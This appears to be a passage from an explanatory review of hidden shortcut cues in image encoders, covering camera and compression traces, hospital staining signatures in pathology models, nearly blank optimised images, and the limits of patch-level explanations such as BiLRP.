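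Camera settings are harder to study because they correlate with a picture's subject. Bird photographers, for example, use long lenses. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each photograph, leaving a border about three pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel image. They also made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. The classifiers then had to identify the camera's manufacturer from nine options using only the border, where guessing would be right 11% of the time. Classifiers built on every CLIP-type encoder were right more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%. No classifier built on a self-supervised encoder reached 30%.

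A classifier can detect a camera trace that hardly affects the similarity between images, so Ramos and colleagues also counted how many of each uncovered photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). The share was 70.0% for one CLIP model, 59.0% for SigLIP, 58.3% for MoCo v3, 54.1% for DINOv2 and 53.1% for a supervised transformer. These figures reflect subject matter as well as camera type, since people photograph different things with phones than with other cameras.

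### When traces conflict with the class

A trace can be harmless in one collection of images and cause errors in another. In an invented example, a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 10 to other dogs and 8 to cats because of what the pictures show, and sharing the same compression adds 3. The photograph still matches dogs best, by 13 to 11, if all the images share its compression, but it matches cats best, by 11 to 10, if only the cats do.

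| Which images share the test image's compression | Similarity to dogs | Similarity to cats | Label of the nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 13 | 11 | Dog |
| None of them | 10 | 8 | Dog |
| Only the dogs | 13 | 8 | Dog |
| Only the cats | 10 | 11 | Cat |

Most robustness tests resemble the second row, because they alter only the test images. The label in that row is still correct, so such a test would not reveal the problem.

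Ramos and colleagues compared the four situations on ImageNet and on iNaturalist photographs, labelling each test image by its nearest neighbours. Accuracy fell only slightly when the test image was processed differently from all the others, or when they assigned the processing at random. It changed much more when the test image's processing matched that of the right class or the wrong ones. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, but the choice of resizing method mostly made no difference. CLIP-type encoders were the most affected, followed by some supervised encoders, especially ConvNeXt models. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected. The researchers call the matched arrangements extreme because they rebuilt the training set for each test image.

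The camera test used 730 pairs of photographs taken for the study. Each pair shows the same scene from the same angle, photographed once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The encoder had to find the partner of a given picture. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given picture, and the CLIP-type encoders lost the most. One was almost perfect when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but fell below 85% when they came from the same type. Since both cameras photographed the same scenes, this result does not depend on what people like to photograph with their phones.

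### Why encoders learn these traces

In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues traced the sensitivity to the training data. If pictures of one class tend to share a compression setting, an encoder can use the setting to predict the class. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They then trained a ResNet-50 several times, varying the share of images that received their class's setting instead of a random one.

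When the training images' compression settings were unrelated to their classes, a linear classifier could barely identify the setting from the trained network's representations. It did better on a network trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that ImageNet contains a weak link between compression and class. As the link grew stronger, the representations contained more information about compression, and also about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. A strong link lowered accuracy on ordinary test images and raised it on test images with the same link. The researchers had deliberately produced a Clever Hans strategy based on a cue that nobody would see.

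They repeated the experiment with captions. About 40 million images in a cleaned version of LAION-2B still have their camera data. Photos with captions about football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photos with captions about plots of land. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images in which the link between caption topic and camera settings was strong, natural or weak (0.40, 0.26 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). They trained a ResNet-50 on each set with CLIP's training objective. Camera traces disrupted scene and object recognition most in the model trained on the strong-link set and tended to disrupt it least in the one trained on the weak-link set. But a classifier's accuracy at predicting the settings from the representations followed no clear pattern.

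CLIP's sensitivity to cameras, like its sensitivity to printed words, therefore depends on its data as well as its training rule. Self-supervised encoders can also use these traces, because two crops of one photograph share its compression and camera. The way training alters the crops probably limits this. When Stojnić and colleagues added colour shifts, blur and conversion to grey to the training of a supervised ResNet-50, its sensitivity to both kinds of trace fell by a large factor. DINOv2 uses the same alterations. SimCLR's colour shifts and blur should give it some protection, but neither study names SimCLR or Barlow Twins among its encoders.

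The altered training also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on unusual versions of ImageNet, from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from ignoring camera traces, because a network trained on grey images should be better at sketches anyway. For encoders that were already trained, the researchers added a linear layer that hides compression from a classifier meant to detect it. This helped the most sensitive encoders most and sometimes hurt DINOv2.

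### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Laboratories stain and scan thin slices of tissue for pathologists to examine. Their dyes and scanners differ, so an image also shows which laboratory it came from. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested how strongly pathology encoders record this information. Dippel, an author of the 2024 Clever Hans study, also worked on this one.

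According to BIFOLD, researchers tested 20 encoders on samples in which the hospitals and biological classes were balanced, unlike the sources and diagnoses in the merged X-ray collection. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that, for every encoder, a linear classifier could identify the source hospital of most image patches from their representations. The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), describes weaknesses in all 20 encoders after tests that included diagnosis, retrieval of similar cases and clustering.

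An encoder can represent which hospital an image came from without causing wrong diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) connects the two by tracing errors to particular images. When a downstream classifier named the wrong type of cancer, the cause was typically images of other cancers from the same hospital. As in the last row of the dog and cat table, a tumour from one hospital lies closer to a different tumour with the same stain than to the same type of tumour from another hospital. The study also found that the hospital was easier to predict from the representations than the type of cancer.

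More training data does not seem to solve the problem. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites several comparisons in which encoders represented the hospital and scanner more strongly than the biology, regardless of how much data they were trained on.

But hospitals also differ in their patients, so comparing hospitals cannot fully separate the effects of patients from those of equipment. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports a controlled experiment that varied the staining and scanning of rare soft-tissue tumours and tested seven AI models. The results were more encouraging, as three of the models (UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN) were fairly robust to the changes, particularly when the training set for the diagnosis included a few slides with varied stains. A classifier can therefore learn to ignore a stain that its encoder records, as in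 the example with text and lungs.

### Nearly blank images

An image can have high similarity to a target without depicting anything. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a white square of 224 by 224 pixels and a target, such as CLIP's representation of "a photo of a" followed by a class name. For each target, a program tried 50,000 changes, each to one colour value of one random pixel, and kept only those that raised the cosine similarity to the target.

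For CLIP, the finished images differed from plain white in about 440 of 150,528 values. Their average similarity to the class name was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class and 0.18 for the blank square. The intended class ranked first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. For DINOv3, which has no text encoder, the target was the average representation of a class's photographs. The intended class ranked first in 85.8% of cases, although the average similarity was 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for real photographs.

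A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that an image contains the matching object, and anyone who can add images to a search collection can exploit this. The result is much less useful for explaining why two natural photographs are similar. Images with the same number of random changes performed close to chance, so the search had to find a very particular pattern. The patterns hardly worked on other encoders, even CLIP models with a different patch size, and compression, cropping, blur or resizing usually spoiled them. Ordinary photographs have been compressed and resized many times. When Gupta and colleagues gradually blended a nearly blank image into a real photograph of the class, the similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered. This suggests that real photographs do not get their scores from a weaker form of the same pattern.

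### Which cues a line between patches can display

BiLRP could show a shared background such as grass. If the grass in two pictures adds to their similarity, lines should connect the grassy areas, which a viewer can recognise. BiLRP could also mark the scattered dots in a nearly blank image. In either case, showing that the encoder relies on the marked feature would require a further test, such as replacing the grass.

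Compression and camera traces, like the sharpness of an X-ray, cover the whole image, so their effect on the similarity score is spread over many pairs of patches. Suppose each image has 14 by 14 patches, which makes 38,416 pairs between two images. A logo that fills four patches in both images and accounts for 10% of the score adds about 0.6% for each of its 16 pairs. A compression trace that accounts for 30% of the score, spread evenly, adds less than 0.001% for each pair. Although the trace contributes three times as much in total, the lines drawn for its pairs would be about 800 times fainter, probably too faint to show.

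Real traces are uneven because compression leaves more visible errors along edges, so some lines might be strong enough to appear. These lines would end on the outline of a dog or a truck, and a viewer would mistake them for a sensible match between two objects. Tissue stains create the same problem. They colour the cells that a pathologist needs to see, so a line between two groups of cells cannot show whether the encoder matched their shape or their dye.

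Breaking the similarity score down by frequency, as in the explanation of D2Neighbors, might reveal such traces, but that calculation applies to distances between pixels and would have to be derived again for an encoder. A simpler test is to change the trace directly, by saving one of the two photographs again at a different compression setting or scanning the same tissue slide on a second machine, and measure how far the similarity falls.
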